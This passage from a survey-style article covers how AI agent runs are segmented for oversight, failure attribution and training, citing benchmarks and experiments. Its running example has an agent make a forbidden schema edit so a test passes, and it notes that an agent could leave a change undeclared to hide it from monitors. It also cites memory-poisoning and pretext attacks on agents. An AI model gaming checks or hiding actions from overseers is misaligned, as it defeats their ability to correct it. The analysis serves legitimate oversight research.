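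Here $x_k$ is everything in the run before the phase, $h_k$ is the hypothesis, $A_k$ is the sequence of actions taken under it, $E_k$ is the evidence those actions produced, and $b_k$ is the closing boundary, either the next declaration or the end of the run. Failed commands and detours stay in the phase as long as the hypothesis stays the same. Refuting a hypothesis counts as progress because it rules out a possible cause.

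One of Wei's runs had four phases. The agent was repairing a program that cleans up web pages. The program was returning some page elements in reverse order.

| Phase | Hypothesis, in simplified form | Agent's own check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program visits the elements in reverse order | Fails |
| 2 | An insertion function updates the page but not its list of elements | Passes |
| 3 | The bundled library reports elements differently from a newer version | Fails |
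| 4 | A function closes the first open element instead of the last | Passes |

The agent's check passed in phase 2, but the agent didn't find the real cause until phase 4. The longest phase was about six times as long as the shortest, so dividing the run into equal parts would not have matched the phases.

Wei collected 904 runs, mostly of agents repairing software or solving other programming tasks, and kept 2,721 phases from them for closer review. The median phase had 9.5 tool calls, and a tenth of the phases had 37 or more. The average declaration was 52 tokens long. Together, the declarations equaled about 9.8% of the text the agents generated but only 0.57% of the full transcripts, which consist mostly of tool output.

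The runs differed from ordinary work in that a reviewer model, which could see the correct fix, intervened if an agent failed the hidden tests twice. It rejected the agent's current hypothesis and suggested a direction. This produced many cases in which an agent abandoned a wrong idea for a better one, but it may also have made the phases more distinct than they would be if agents changed hypotheses unprompted.

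Declared phases could make a run easier to review because they link each edit to the agent's stated reason for it. For each phase, Wei kept the hypothesis, the edits, the tests and a few search results, which reduced the transcripts to 6.5% of their length and preserved nearly every edit and test. But the same selection without phases preserved just as many edits and tests in even less space.

### Finding the phases without the declarations

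A program can easily find declarations in a log, but finding them doesn't show that anything else changed at those points. Wei therefore deleted the declarations, removed the hypotheses wherever else they appeared, and tested what observers could recover from the actions.

In one test, a language model had to match the blocks of actions from a run to that run's hypotheses. It matched 48% of the blocks correctly, compared with 22% expected from guessing. A simple comparison of the words in each block and hypothesis reached 35%, so some of the model's success came from shared vocabulary.

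A larger test compared the declared phases with blocks of equal length from the same 374 runs. The model matched 49.5% of the phases and 43.1% of the equal blocks, compared with 20.8% expected by chance. The difference between phases and blocks was statistically significant, but the improvement over chance for equal blocks was more than three quarters of that for phases. Neighboring actions often serve the same hypothesis wherever the boundaries are placed, so their exact placement accounted for only a modest part of the result.

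Wei also tried to find the boundaries in 13 runs by reading only the commands, their outputs and a machine-written description of each command. Wei couldn't see the number of boundaries or the hypotheses, and didn't know the code well. Wei placed 62 marks, and 24 of the 40 declared boundaries had a mark within one step. On average, 62 random marks would have matched 11.5.

This is good evidence that the phases leave traces in the agent's behavior, but the annotator had also designed the method, and more than half the marks matched no boundary. The result also looks much weaker on WindowDiff, the boundary error rate described earlier, where Wei scored 0.484. Wei chose the count of matches as the main measure after calculating the alternatives.

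A rule that cuts the run wherever the agent runs a test did no better than chance.

| Who or what placed the marks | Marks | Boundaries matched, out of 40 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei, without seeing the declarations | 62 | 24 | 11.5 |
| Rule: cut only at standard test commands | 41 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Rule: cut at any kind of check | 273 | 29 | 29.4 |

Wei calls the phases "legible but not derivable", meaning that an observer can partly recover them but a simple rule can't reproduce them. The claim about observers has fair support, but the claim about rules is too broad, because Wei tried only rules based on tests and didn't ask a capable language model to find the boundaries. The results still show that an overseer shouldn't assume that a new line of reasoning begins whenever the agent runs a test.

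### What training on the phases achieved

Wei then used the phases to train a model with 27 billion parameters by direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of a better text relative to a worse one. Each of the 2,551 training examples contained the part of a run before a phase boundary, with a better and a worse hypothesis about the next phase.

The training had almost no effect on new problems. On 91 held-out choices between two hypotheses, where the wrong one was a detour designed to be tempting, the model made the same decisions as before. Its preferences shifted, but typically by less than a tenth of what it would have taken to change a decision. On 60 choices written like most of the training examples, four decisions changed, all from wrong to right, which could easily be chance ($p = 0.125$). In a trial on 20 software tasks, the model solved 14 both before and after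 training.

Wei concludes that the training examples were too similar, which fits the difference between the two sets of choices. The experiment doesn't show whether phases are a good unit for training, because Wei didn't train a comparison model on examples cut at other boundaries.

### Can an overseer trust the declaration?

A declared hypothesis is the agent's own account of its work, and the agent may be mistaken, leave something out or mislead. Wei's matching tests show that actions tend to correspond to declared hypotheses, but not that the hypotheses caused the actions. To test that, a researcher could change the hypothesis in the agent's context and see whether its next actions change.

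Li, Zhang and colleagues came closer to such a test in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026). They used puzzle games in which one model, the planner, sets subgoals and another, the actor, carries them out. Each subgoal starts a new segment in the logs of such a system. The researchers had both models describe the same state of the game. In 82.9% of the runs where the actor pursued every subgoal it received, the two models' descriptions still contradicted each other at least once. For example, an actor accepted the planner's subgoal, but its description put a box one column too far to the right, and it pushed the box to a spot that made the puzzle impossible to solve.

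They then kept the subgoal fixed and gave the actor correct facts about the state of the game. When the subgoal was impossible, GPT-5.6-sol returned it to the planner in 94.5% of cases, compared with 0.4% without the facts. The actor's behavior therefore depended heavily on information that wasn't in the subgoal.

This problem may be smaller for coding agents, which mostly read text. When the researchers replaced screenshots of the games with written descriptions, the disagreement rate between two copies of GPT-5.6-sol fell from 41.6% to 2.5%. A single agent also has no second model to disagree with. But a declaration can accurately state the agent's aim and still omit the false belief that explains its mistake.

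An agent can also fail to declare a change. Suppose its hypothesis is still that the parser is at fault when it edits the schema at L8 as a quick way to get the test to pass. It has no new hypothesis to declare, so L8 stays in the phase about the parser. An agent could produce the same record on purpose to hide the edit. If an overseer divides a run by the agent's declarations, the agent influences what the overseer sees as one unit.

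A monitor can still compare each step with a declaration, as it can with a plan. Without a declaration, it would have to infer what the agent was trying to do before it could detect that L8 was out of place.

### Having a model mark the stages afterwards

Most existing logs contain no declarations, so an observer has to find the larger units afterwards. *AgentPProf* (Zheng, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this with a language model. The tool is meant to show developers which kinds of work take the most time and money across many runs.

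The model reads a run and marks each point where the agent switches to a different piece of work. It names each piece with a short phrase, such as "diagnose authentication", and then looks for smaller pieces inside it. The resulting divisions are nested, like those people make when they watch human activity. In three failed attempts to set up a server for code, diagnosing authentication took 46% of the agents' tokens but only 21% of their operations, so a developer who counted tool calls would have underestimated the problem.

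Zheng and colleagues used two scores to compare the model's divisions with 2,948 stages that people had marked in 405 coding runs. *Boundary F1* counts a cut as correct only if it is in exactly the same place as a human one. *B-cubed F1* measures agreement on which steps belong together. If a person puts L6–L9 in one stage and the model divides it into L6–L7 and L8–L9, the B-cubed precision for these steps is 1, because each of the model's groups lies within a single human stage. The recall is 0.5, because each group covers half of that stage. Combining the two gives an F1 of 0.67.

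| How the run was divided | B-cubed precision | B-cubed recall | B-cubed F1 | Boundary F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol reads the whole run | 0.793 | 0.736 | 0.764 | 0.480 |
| Statistical rule without a language model | 0.782 | 0.575 | 0.663 | 0.266 |
| Small language model, one turn at a time | 0.557 | 0.792 | 0.650 | 0.257 |
| Grouping by type of action | 0.891 | 0.388 | 0.541 | – |
| The log's own steps | 0.983 | 0.221 | 0.361 | 0.246 |

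GPT-5.6-sol had the highest F1 scores on both measures, but it often put the cuts in different places from the human annotators, which could move a step like L8 into the wrong unit. It also made more divisions, with about 11 marks per run compared with about seven human stages.

The human labels come from CodeTraceBench, a dataset that Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe in *CodeTracer*. They labeled every step themselves as one of five kinds of work: checking the environment, installing software, inspecting and debugging, changing code, or verifying the change. A stage is an unbroken sequence of steps with the same label. A second person independently labeled 15% of the runs, and they report a kappa of 0.73 for agreement on the step where a failure began. They give no agreement figure for the stages, so we can't tell how well a second person would have scored in the table.

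The annotators also labeled stages by the kind of work, while the model was instructed to look for changes in the agent's goal. If an agent reads a file, edits it and runs a test to repair a login, a person following the five labels would mark three stages, but the model might reasonably mark one. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the different definitions rather than from mistakes.

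On another dataset, which contained recordings of desktop tasks, the same instructions led GPT-5.6-sol to choose larger units than the human ones, which hurt its score. It scored 0.448 on B-cubed F1, while a statistical rule scored 0.786. A similar difference in unit size had led Dickman's observers to disagree with one another.

Marking stages afterwards works on any log, but the model that did this had to read almost 30,000 tokens per run. The agents in Wei's study wrote only about 270 tokens of declarations per run, though this method has to be set up before the work starts.

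### Three divisions of the example

The table divides steps L4 to L14 by type of tool, by subgoal and by hypothesis. It leaves out the messages at L10 and L11 because they contain no tool calls.

| Division | Units | Unit that contains the schema edit |
|---|---|---|
| By type of tool | L4, L5, L6, L7, L8, L9, L12–L13, L14 | L8 |
| By subgoal | L4–L5, L6–L9, L12, L13–L14 | L6–L9 |
| By hypothesis | L4–L7, L8–L9, L12–L14 | L8–L9 |

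Dividing by type of tool isolates the schema edit, but only because the agent happened to run a test before and after it. If the agent had edited the parser and the schema one after the other, both edits would be in the same unit, as they are in L12–L13. The label "edit" also doesn't help an overseer distinguish L8 from the permitted change at L6, since both are edits.

The subgoals here are to find the relevant code, get the test to pass, restore the schema, and get the test to pass without changing the schema. The forbidden edit falls in the same unit as the permitted one because both were attempts to make the test pass. A reviewer could separate the two edits by choosing smaller subgoals, such as "change the parser" and "change the schema". But someone who doesn't yet know that the schema matters has no particular reason to choose subgoals that small.

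For the third division, suppose the agent declares before L4 that the parser mishandles dates in UTC, before L8 that the database column can't store the time zone, and before L12 that the parser should convert dates before saving them. The schema edit and the test that seemed to confirm it then form their own unit. The declaration before L8 also identifies the database column as the thing to change, so an overseer who compares it with L1 can see the conflict.

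The comparison with L1 is still essential, because L8–L9 is a success by the agent's own check, as the second phase of Wei's example was.

A monitor that reads the declaration before L8 could also stop the edit, but only if the agent declares its hypothesis before acting. When Wei moved all the boundaries earlier or later, the model matched actions to hypotheses most accurately with boundaries two messages before the declarations (27% correct, against 22% at the declarations). Wei didn't test whether this difference was more than chance, but suggests that agents may recognize a new direction before they write it down. Two messages are typically one tool call and its result, and the agent needs only one call to change the schema.

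## Can reviewers find the step where a long run went wrong?

When a run fails, a developer usually wants to know which step to fix. Researchers call this task *failure attribution*. A reviewer reads the full record of the failed run and names the step responsible and, if several agents took part, the agent. Users' complaints aren't a reliable guide, because users complain after the cause has occurred and often don't identify it. The software records every step, so reviewers don't have to decide where each one begins and ends, but they do have to agree on which one to blame.

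### Three points in a failing run

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) marks three points in each failed run. The *decisive error* is the one that determines the eventual failure. *Lock-in* is the point after which the agent never recovers. The *first observable sign* is the first evidence in the log that something is wrong.

In one example, an agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6, it had committed to the wrong directory. The first error message came at step 23, when the agent tried to save the finished site to the repository.

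Suppose the example session ends at L10 and a checker fails it because the schema has changed. The decisive error is the schema edit at L8. The agent could still undo the edit after L9, so failure locks in only at L10, when the agent reports and stops. The first sign of trouble is the user's objection at L11, after the run is over. If the edit had destroyed records on a live database, failure would have locked in at L8.

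If the run instead continues to L15, the agent repairs the schema and L8 is no longer a decisive error. Whether a step counts as a decisive error therefore depends on where the reviewer decides the run ends.

Zhao and colleagues marked the decisive error, the point where failure locked in, and the first sign of failure in 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. The median run had 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at around step 12, and the first sign at around step 16. In at least half the runs, failure locked in no more than one step after the decisive error. A reviewer who searches just before the first error message will often look in the wrong place, and a live monitor has very little time to act.

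They tested live monitoring by giving a language model only the beginning of a run and having it detect whether failure had already locked in. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught at most 28.8% of the cases and raised the alarm before lock-in in fewer than 9% of failures. It caught 3% of the failures in which the agent had ignored a requirement, such as L8, when it was given only the task's name, and 22% when it was also given the requirements.

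### Rival definitions of the step to blame

The earliest well-known benchmark for this task is Who&When, from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It defines a decisive error as a mistaken action that, if replaced with a correct one, would have let the run succeed. If several mistakes meet this definition, the reviewer picks the earliest.

Under this definition, the decisive step in the example could be L6. If the first parser edit had been right, the test would have passed at L7 and the agent would have had no reason to touch the schema. The thought experiment also assumes the agent acts correctly after the replaced step. Taken literally, this assumption makes almost any mistake decisive if the run could still have succeeded at that point, even one the agent later repaired.

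*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest step that introduces a decisive error left unrepaired at the end of the run.

| Benchmark | Step to name | In the example, if it ends at L10 |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success | L6 |
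| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | Earliest point at which failure is inevitable | L10 |
| *LongRCA Bench* | Earliest step that introduces a decisive, unrepaired error | L8, or arguably L6 |

L6 is arguable under the last definition because the inadequate parser edit is also still in place at L10.

Definitions can also differ on which agent is responsible. Suppose a second agent reviewed the changes after L9 and approved them. Chen, Wang and colleagues would blame the reviewing agent, because the error was recoverable until that agent missed it. *LongRCA Bench* would still attribute the failure to L8, because under its rules a missed check doesn't replace the step that introduced the error. Which answer is more useful depends on whether a developer wants to improve the reviewing agent or the coding agent.

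### What happened when people looked for the step

*LongRCA Bench* contains 1,140 failed runs in software repair, terminal work, travel planning, customer service and web browsing. Travel planning makes up 60% of them. The runs average 156 steps, and the median run continues for 48 steps after the error that reviewers were supposed to find.

Twenty-two master's and doctoral students in computer science labeled the runs, typically spending 30 to 40 minutes on each. Their rules excluded any error that an agent repaired before the end, which is sensible because 71% of the successful runs in Zhao and colleagues' study had also recovered from at least one error. If one agent gave another a faulty instruction, the students were to blame the step that gave the instruction, unless the second agent departed from it or added a new decisive error, in which case they were to blame the second agent's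 step.

One case shows how hard these rules are to apply. A team of agents planned a three-day trip on a budget of $1,200. A search tool returned nightly prices without labeling them as such, and the accommodation agent recorded them as totals for two nights. Other agents later checked the budget, and one corrected a separate arithmetic mistake, but they all kept the lodging figure. Two nights at $317 plus $596 for flights come to $1,230, over budget before any food.

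The official answer is step 73, where the agent recorded the first of five apartments with the wrong kind of price. But the team chose the second apartment, recorded at step 74, and the log doesn't show that one record influenced the other. A reviewer who answered "step 74" would have identified the right misunderstanding and the record that led to the budget overrun, but their answer would not match the official one.

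In the main round, more than one person labeled 294 of the runs, which gives 310 pairs of answers. A "role" in the table is an agent's job in the team, such as planner or verifier.

| Pairs of annotators | Same step | Within five steps | More than 20 steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 310 pairs | 40.3% | 50.3% | 38.1% |
| 205 pairs who blamed the same role | 59.0% | 67.3% | 24.4% |
| 105 pairs who blamed different roles | 3.8% | 17.1% | 64.8% |

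The annotators agreed on the responsible role in 66.1% of pairs and on the exact step in 40.3%. With a median of 145 steps to choose from, random guesses would almost never match, so people often did recognize the same error. But only 31 of the 185 pairs who chose different steps were within five steps of each other, so giving credit for near misses, as some agreement measures do, would raise agreement only slightly. Most of the pairs who chose different steps also explained the failure differently.

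### Why they disagreed

Inadequate instructions and training probably caused some of the disagreement. In a practice round on 100 runs, annotators chose the same step in 24.7% of pairs. The researchers then improved the way annotators searched the logs and recorded evidence, without changing the definition or rules. Agreement in the main round was much higher, although its runs may also have been easier.

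The runs themselves are also hard to judge. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, agreement between experts (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.64 on the step where a run went wrong and 0.72 on the responsible component, even though the runs were mostly much shorter and the records included everything each agent had received. The logs in Who&When contain what the agents wrote but not what they had been given to read, and Chen, Wang and colleagues judged that reviewers therefore can't reliably attribute at least 21% of its failures.

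A third possibility, which *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues for, is that there is often no single correct answer about which step caused a failure. In 289 runs, three experts marked every step they considered a cause of failure. All three marked only 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them marked, and 56.1% were marked by just one expert. In one example, the experts disagreed because one expected the agents to search the web first and another thought it acceptable to start with code.

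This is good evidence that experts have different ideas of how a run should have gone. It is weaker evidence that the question has no answer, because the researchers deliberately gave the experts no guiding perspective. Many steps will also get only one vote if one expert marks every questionable step and another marks only serious errors.

*LongRCA Bench* describes a review process that helps to distinguish between these explanations. Two experts compared the annotators' written reasons with the full record, and a final check covered every run. The researchers excluded 60 of 1,200 runs because the cause remained ambiguous, the labels were invalid or the evidence was inadequate. For the other 95%, they settled on a step they considered defensible. If most failures had no best answer even under fixed rules, we would expect them to have excluded many more runs.

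But experts who must give one answer can often settle on one with a tiebreaker, such as choosing the earliest candidate. Zhang, Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their figures don't show whether other experts would independently reach the same labels. In the main round, 747 of the 1,041 runs had only one annotator, so no disagreement about them could appear before the final check.

The most likely explanation is that long runs often contain several connected errors, and that reviewers can usually pick one of them by following detailed rules. Which step they pick depends partly on the rules. This is acceptable for comparing methods or debugging a system, as long as everyone uses the same rules, but the other errors can still do harm.

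An overseer can't exclude difficult runs the way a benchmark can. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends first checking whether a broken test or environment made a correct action look wrong. If the evidence still doesn't distinguish between plausible causes, the verdict should be "unresolved".

### Can a model find it instead?

The best automatic method in *LongRCA Bench* found the exact step where the run went wrong in 24.1% of runs. The method, RCTA, has a language model summarize the log in segments and propose suspicious steps. It then retrieves the original text of those steps, together with earlier instructions from other agents, and checks whether the error was already in those instructions. The next-best method found the step in 13.2% of runs, and the model found it in 7.6% when given the whole log.

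RCTA named the responsible role correctly in 51.1% of runs, only 10.8 percentage points more than the 40.3% that would come from always naming the most common role for each kind of task. Stronger models helped somewhat. On a sample of 200 runs, the best result with any model was 31.5%.

Human disagreement limits how high these scores can go. On the runs with several annotators, RCTA matched a randomly chosen annotator's step about 23.5% of the time, a little over half the 40.3% rate at which two annotators matched each other. RCTA's results also varied between attempts. When the researchers applied it three times to 30 runs, any two attempts produced the same step only 50% to 57% of the time.

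The method's main difficulty seems to be choosing the correct step from the passages it retrieves, rather than the size of the log. In a separate test, those passages included the correct step in 63% of runs, but the method chose it in only 28%.

The earlier results on the Who&When benchmark were also poor, although its runs are much shorter, with a median of ten steps. The three experts who labeled its 184 failures were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled those by discussion. The best method in the original study found the step where the run went wrong in 14.2% of cases. Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested five older methods with a newer model, and these scored 30.4% to 36.4% on Who&When but only 2.8% to 13.2% on the longer runs. RCTA scored 41.8% on Who&When and 24.1% on the longer runs.

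Length probably explains part of this gap, but the tasks and agents differ too. Within *LongRCA Bench*, RCTA found the step in 34.8% of runs with up to 63 steps. In longer runs, its accuracy ranged from 18.5% to 23.6% and did not fall steadily as runs got longer.

### When no single step is at fault

Failure attribution assumes that there is a bad step, but a violation can come from a combination of steps that each look acceptable alone. Suppose the agent in the example had written a script that changes the schema, added the script to the test's setup, and then run the test. Writing a script changes nothing by itself, agents often edit test setups, and the user wants the test to run.

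*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of evidence *compositional*. Safety evidence can also be *sparse*, with a few revealing steps among many harmless ones, or *delayed*, with a long gap between an early cue and its consequence. A reviewer may be able to name one bad step when the evidence is sparse or delayed, but not necessarily when it is compositional.

Their system judges the run as a whole. One part reads the full run and compresses it into 16 vectors (lists of numbers), and another part rereads the run with these vectors as a guide. Training uses only a label of safe or unsafe for each run, so nobody has to identify the step at fault.

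With one of the four models tested, TRACE correctly classified 91.6% of the runs in a safety benchmark, compared with 83.1% for MAGE, which reads step by step and keeps notes in a fixed-size memory. On another benchmark, as the material grew to more than 8,000 words, TRACE's safety rate fell from about 79% to 76%, while MAGE's fell from 78% to 55%. Hong and colleagues suggest that MAGE has to select what to store before later steps show what matters. A person who follows a run live has the same problem.

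The main comparison didn't include a system that judges each step in isolation, so it doesn't show how much such a system would miss. The examples Hong and colleagues analyze in the length test are also ordinary paragraphs, which may be unlike tool calls. The bigger drawback for an overseer is that TRACE gives a verdict on the whole run and people can't read the compressed vectors, so the overseer may learn that a run was unsafe without learning what to undo.

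### Naming a chain instead of a step

A reviewer can also name a main cause and then list the other parts of the run that contributed. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, do this for 1,351 runs. They start from an action, such as an unsafe tool call, and look for its causes earlier in the record. They count a tool call and its result as one component, which matches the definition of a step used here. User messages, stored memories and system instructions are also components, so the main cause doesn't have to be something the agent did.

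In one case, an instruction in the agent's memory led it to disclose banking records. The memory was the main cause, and the tool calls between it and the disclosure formed an *execution chain*, the steps by which the agent carried out the harm. In another case, a user built a pretext over several messages, which formed an *attack chain*, before making a request that led the agent to access credentials. That request was the main cause.

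Chen, Sun and colleagues rejected an unordered list of causes because it wouldn't distinguish the main cause from components that only passed information along, and because they expected annotators to agree on it less. A reviewer can also see from the order where the chain could have been broken.

Of the 532 unsafe actions, 24% had an attack chain and 40% had an execution chain, so at least 36% had neither. The chains were mostly short, averaging about one and a half components besides the main cause and the action itself. A single earlier component was therefore often enough to explain an unsafe action, at least judging by these labels, which language models helped produce.

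One automatic method scores each component $c_i$ by how much it raises the probability of the action $y$ as the model reads through the record:

$$s_i = \log p(y \mid c_1, \dots, c_i) - \log p(y \mid c_1, \dots, c_{i-1}).$$

Suppose that the failed test at L7 in the example raises the probability of the schema edit at L8 from 0.01 to 0.20. L7's score is then $\log 20$, or about 3.0, and the method would probably rank it as the main cause of L8. The failed test reasonably explains why the agent edited the schema, but running the test was not a mistake. In the benchmark, this method ranked the labeled main cause first for only 34% of unsafe actions, compared with 62% of actions that served the user's task.

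### What a step is good for

A step is a good place to intervene, because software can block it, undo it or restart the run just before it. Restarting also tests whether a step was to blame without relying on the reviewer's intuition. If the agent starts again from L7 with a reminder about the schema and the run succeeds, that is evidence that L8 mattered. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, rerunning suspected steps raised the accuracy of the best automatic method from 30.3% to 33.3%. The gain is small, perhaps because changing any one of many actions could have made the same run succeed.

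Uncertain verdicts can still be useful when added up over many runs. On one system in Who&When, all three methods identified the agent that caused the most failures, although none found the exact step in even 10% of cases. A developer could use such totals to decide which agent to improve first, but not to justify blaming a particular step in a particular run.

A reviewer needs more than a step number to understand what went wrong. "L8" identifies the edit to undo, but not the condition in L1 that the edit broke or the inadequate fix at L6 that may have led to the edit. If the agent spreads the same change over a script, a test setup and a test run, any single step will leave out part of the violation.

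## Does the choice of unit change what a model learns or a study finds?

If a reviewer blames the wrong step in a run and a developer trains on that verdict, the mistake also affects how the model behaves in later runs. Training applies the verdict to everything in the unit, including harmless steps. Researchers call the problem of dividing an outcome among the actions that led to it *credit assignment*. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on the subject, Zhang (2026) points out that longer runs make the problem worse, because one wrong tool call can bring a penalty on dozens of correct ones.

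### A preference between runs or between segments

Direct preference optimization, which Wei used to train on pairs of better and worse hypotheses, shows the effect of the unit clearly. Write $y_t$ for the agent's output at step $t$ and $h_t$ for everything before it. Then

$$s_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid h_t)}$$

measures how much more likely this output is under the model in training ($\pi$) than under a frozen copy of the original model ($\pi_{\text{ref}}$). With $w$ for the better run and $l$ for the worse one, training on whole runs minimizes

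$$L_{\text{run}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T_w} s_t^w - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} s_t^l\Big]\Big).$$

Here $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the lengths of the two runs, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training on a segment of $k$ steps that begins at an error in step $e$ minimizes

$$L_{\text{seg}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{t=e}^{e+k-1} \big(s_t^w - s_t^l\big)\Big).$$

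In both cases, training pushes every $s_t$ inside the sum by the same amount, upward in the better run and downward in the worse one. With $\beta = 0.1$, that amount is 0.05 at the start of training. Because the formula can only include a step or leave it out, it cannot reflect that L8 was worse than L6.

The table shows how three possible pairs would affect the first parser edit (L6), the forbidden schema edit (L8) and the proper repair (L13).

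| Training pair | L6 | L8 | L13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole session through L15, preferred to a run that never passes the test | Encouraged | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| New run that makes the L13 edit at once, preferred to the run through L10 | Discouraged | Discouraged | Encouraged |
| Segment from L8, replaced by one that makes the L13 edit there | Not in the sum | Discouraged | Encouraged |

Only the segment gives a sensible result for all three steps, but much of the benefit comes from finding the error and restarting the agent there. If the developer restarts the agent after L7, the better and worse runs share L4–L7, and the shared terms cancel even in the whole-run formula. A reviewer who blamed L6 instead would produce a segment that discourages a harmless edit, and reviewers often disagree about which step to blame.

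### From short clips to steps

Researchers have trained models on units of very different sizes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and video games and asked which behavior was better. People needed a while to understand the situation in very short clips, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length. A model then learned to predict a reward for each moment, so that the clips people preferred tended to have higher total rewards.

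When developers applied this approach to chatbots, the unit became a complete response of around 500 tokens. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) returned to smaller units, with people judging each step of a model's solutions to math problems. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) describes later methods that automated the labels. In one, a model continues the solution many times from each step, and the step counts as correct if enough continuations reach the right answer.

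A model rewarded by the sum of its step scores can increase its reward by adding safe steps that contribute nothing. Zhang describes a method called PURE that scores each step by the worst step still to come, so harmless steps can't make up for a bad one.

Developers of reasoning models have often used a single automatic score for the final answer instead. A standard method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times. It gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, which is the attempt's score minus the group's average. This takes few resources, and nobody has to agree on where a step begins. For agents, however, it brings back the problem of rewarding L6, L8 and L13 alike.

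### Segments around an error

Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the segment objective in *SDPO*. Their agent plays a character with a private goal, such as getting a good price, in a conversation with another model. When the agent scored below 7 out of 10 on its goal, GPT-4o picked out the turn where it went wrong. The agent then replayed the conversation five times from that point, and GPT-4o selected the part of the best replay that led to the better result. This segment was paired with one of the same length from the original conversation, which served as the worse example.

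The equal length matters because each turn's reward in the derivation contains an unknown constant, $\log Z$, which cancels when the two sides have the same number of turns. When the numbers differ, $(T_w - T_l)\log Z$ is left over, and the formula omits it. Training collapsed when Ma and colleagues paired three worse turns with one better turn, or five with three.

The table shows scores for the agent's goal when it used different lengths after the error.

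| What the preference covered | Goal score against itself | Goal score against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 7.81 | 7.53 |
| One turn | 7.95 | 7.80 |
| Three turns | 8.40 | 8.10 |
| Five turns | 8.34 | 8.09 |
| A length chosen by GPT-4o | 8.56 | 8.13 |
| All remaining turns | 8.19 | 7.97 |

Three turns clearly worked better than one. The last row is harder to interpret because the two sides usually had different lengths, so the comparison tests the leftover constant as well as the unit. The advantage of letting GPT-4o choose the length is also doubtful. It chose three turns in 89% of cases, so the training data were mostly the same as in the fixed three-turn version. Ma and colleagues also report only one test of each model.

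They also compared SDPO with ETO, an earlier method that uses whole sessions and scored 8.29 when paired with a copy of itself. ETO's better sessions started from scratch, so this comparison changes the examples as well as the unit. The fresh sessions were of higher quality than the replays, but the model learned less from them. Ma and colleagues suggest one reason is that a fresh session may go well because the other speaker behaved differently.

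GPT-4o located the errors, selected the segments and graded the final conversations, so the agent may partly have learned what GPT-4o rates as good negotiation. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of long-running agents, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn more generally that when training and evaluation signals rest on the same assumptions about progress, an error in those assumptions won't show up in the results.

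### Cuts at milestones

Software can find some boundaries without a judge. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, cut runs at verifiable changes, such as picking up the right object in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. They call their method BEACON. If step $t$ belongs to a segment that reaches its milestone at step $t_k$, its reward is

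$$r_t = R_{\text{ms}} \cdot \gamma^{\,t_k - t},$$

where $R_{\text{ms}}$ is the value of a milestone and $\gamma = 0.95$, so steps closer to the milestone earn more. BEACON compares these rewards only with those of other runs that reached the same milestone, then adds the usual advantage for the whole run.

This is meant to solve a large problem. Under GRPO, 39% to 47% of runs reached at least one milestone but failed the task, and received no reward. At the worst point in training, over 40% of actions taken in identical situations were rewarded in one run and penalized in another, depending on what happened later.

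| How training assigned credit | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| One score per run (GRPO) | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Cuts at random places | 74.2% | 57.6% |
| Milestone cuts, same reward for every step in a segment | 71.8% | 64.1% |
| Milestone cuts, reward only for the step that reaches the milestone | 81.2% | 62.1% |
| Milestone cuts, with half the milestones missing | 82.8% | 68.3% |
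| Full BEACON | 91.4% | 75.6% |

WebShop is a simulated online store. The big difference between random cuts and milestones suggests that where the boundaries fall matters a great deal. But BEACON also rewards reaching milestones, which gives the model information about the task that GRPO doesn't provide, while the random version rewards reaching arbitrary points. In the third row, BEACON with the right boundaries but equal rewards did no better on ALFWorld than GRPO, which shows how much depends on what happens inside a segment.

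A badly chosen milestone could even favor the forbidden schema edit in the example session over the permitted parser edit. Suppose the milestone is a passing date test, which the agent reaches at L9. With $R_{\text{ms}} = 1$, the schema edit at L8 gets a return of 0.95 and the parser edit at L6 gets 0.86. If the other runs averaged 0.88 per step, like this one, the segment part of the advantage would be +0.07 for the schema edit and −0.02 for the parser edit. A final check that includes the schema could outweigh this, but only through the part of the advantage that covers the whole run. When Wang and colleagues removed that part, success on ALFWorld fell to 23.4%. They attribute the drop to training that reinforced steps that reached a milestone but led to failure later.

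### Spans that follow the agent's decisions

Many tasks have no milestones that a program can check. In *Beyond Timestamps*, Chen, Lv and colleagues (2026) instead look for boundaries in the agent's written reasoning. They use distillation, in which a model learns from the judgments of a teacher, here the same model with extra hints about the task.

Such a teacher normally scores the agent's fifth step in the situation where the agent took it. But because of the hints, the teacher's reasoning at that point may concern a different decision, and the matching decision may have come at the third step of another attempt. The method therefore compares the reasoning at each step with the teacher's reasoning across other attempts, and has the teacher also score the step in the situations that match best. A new span begins when the pattern of matches changes sharply from one step to the next. The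 method then redistributes the run's credit, first among the spans and then among the steps in each.

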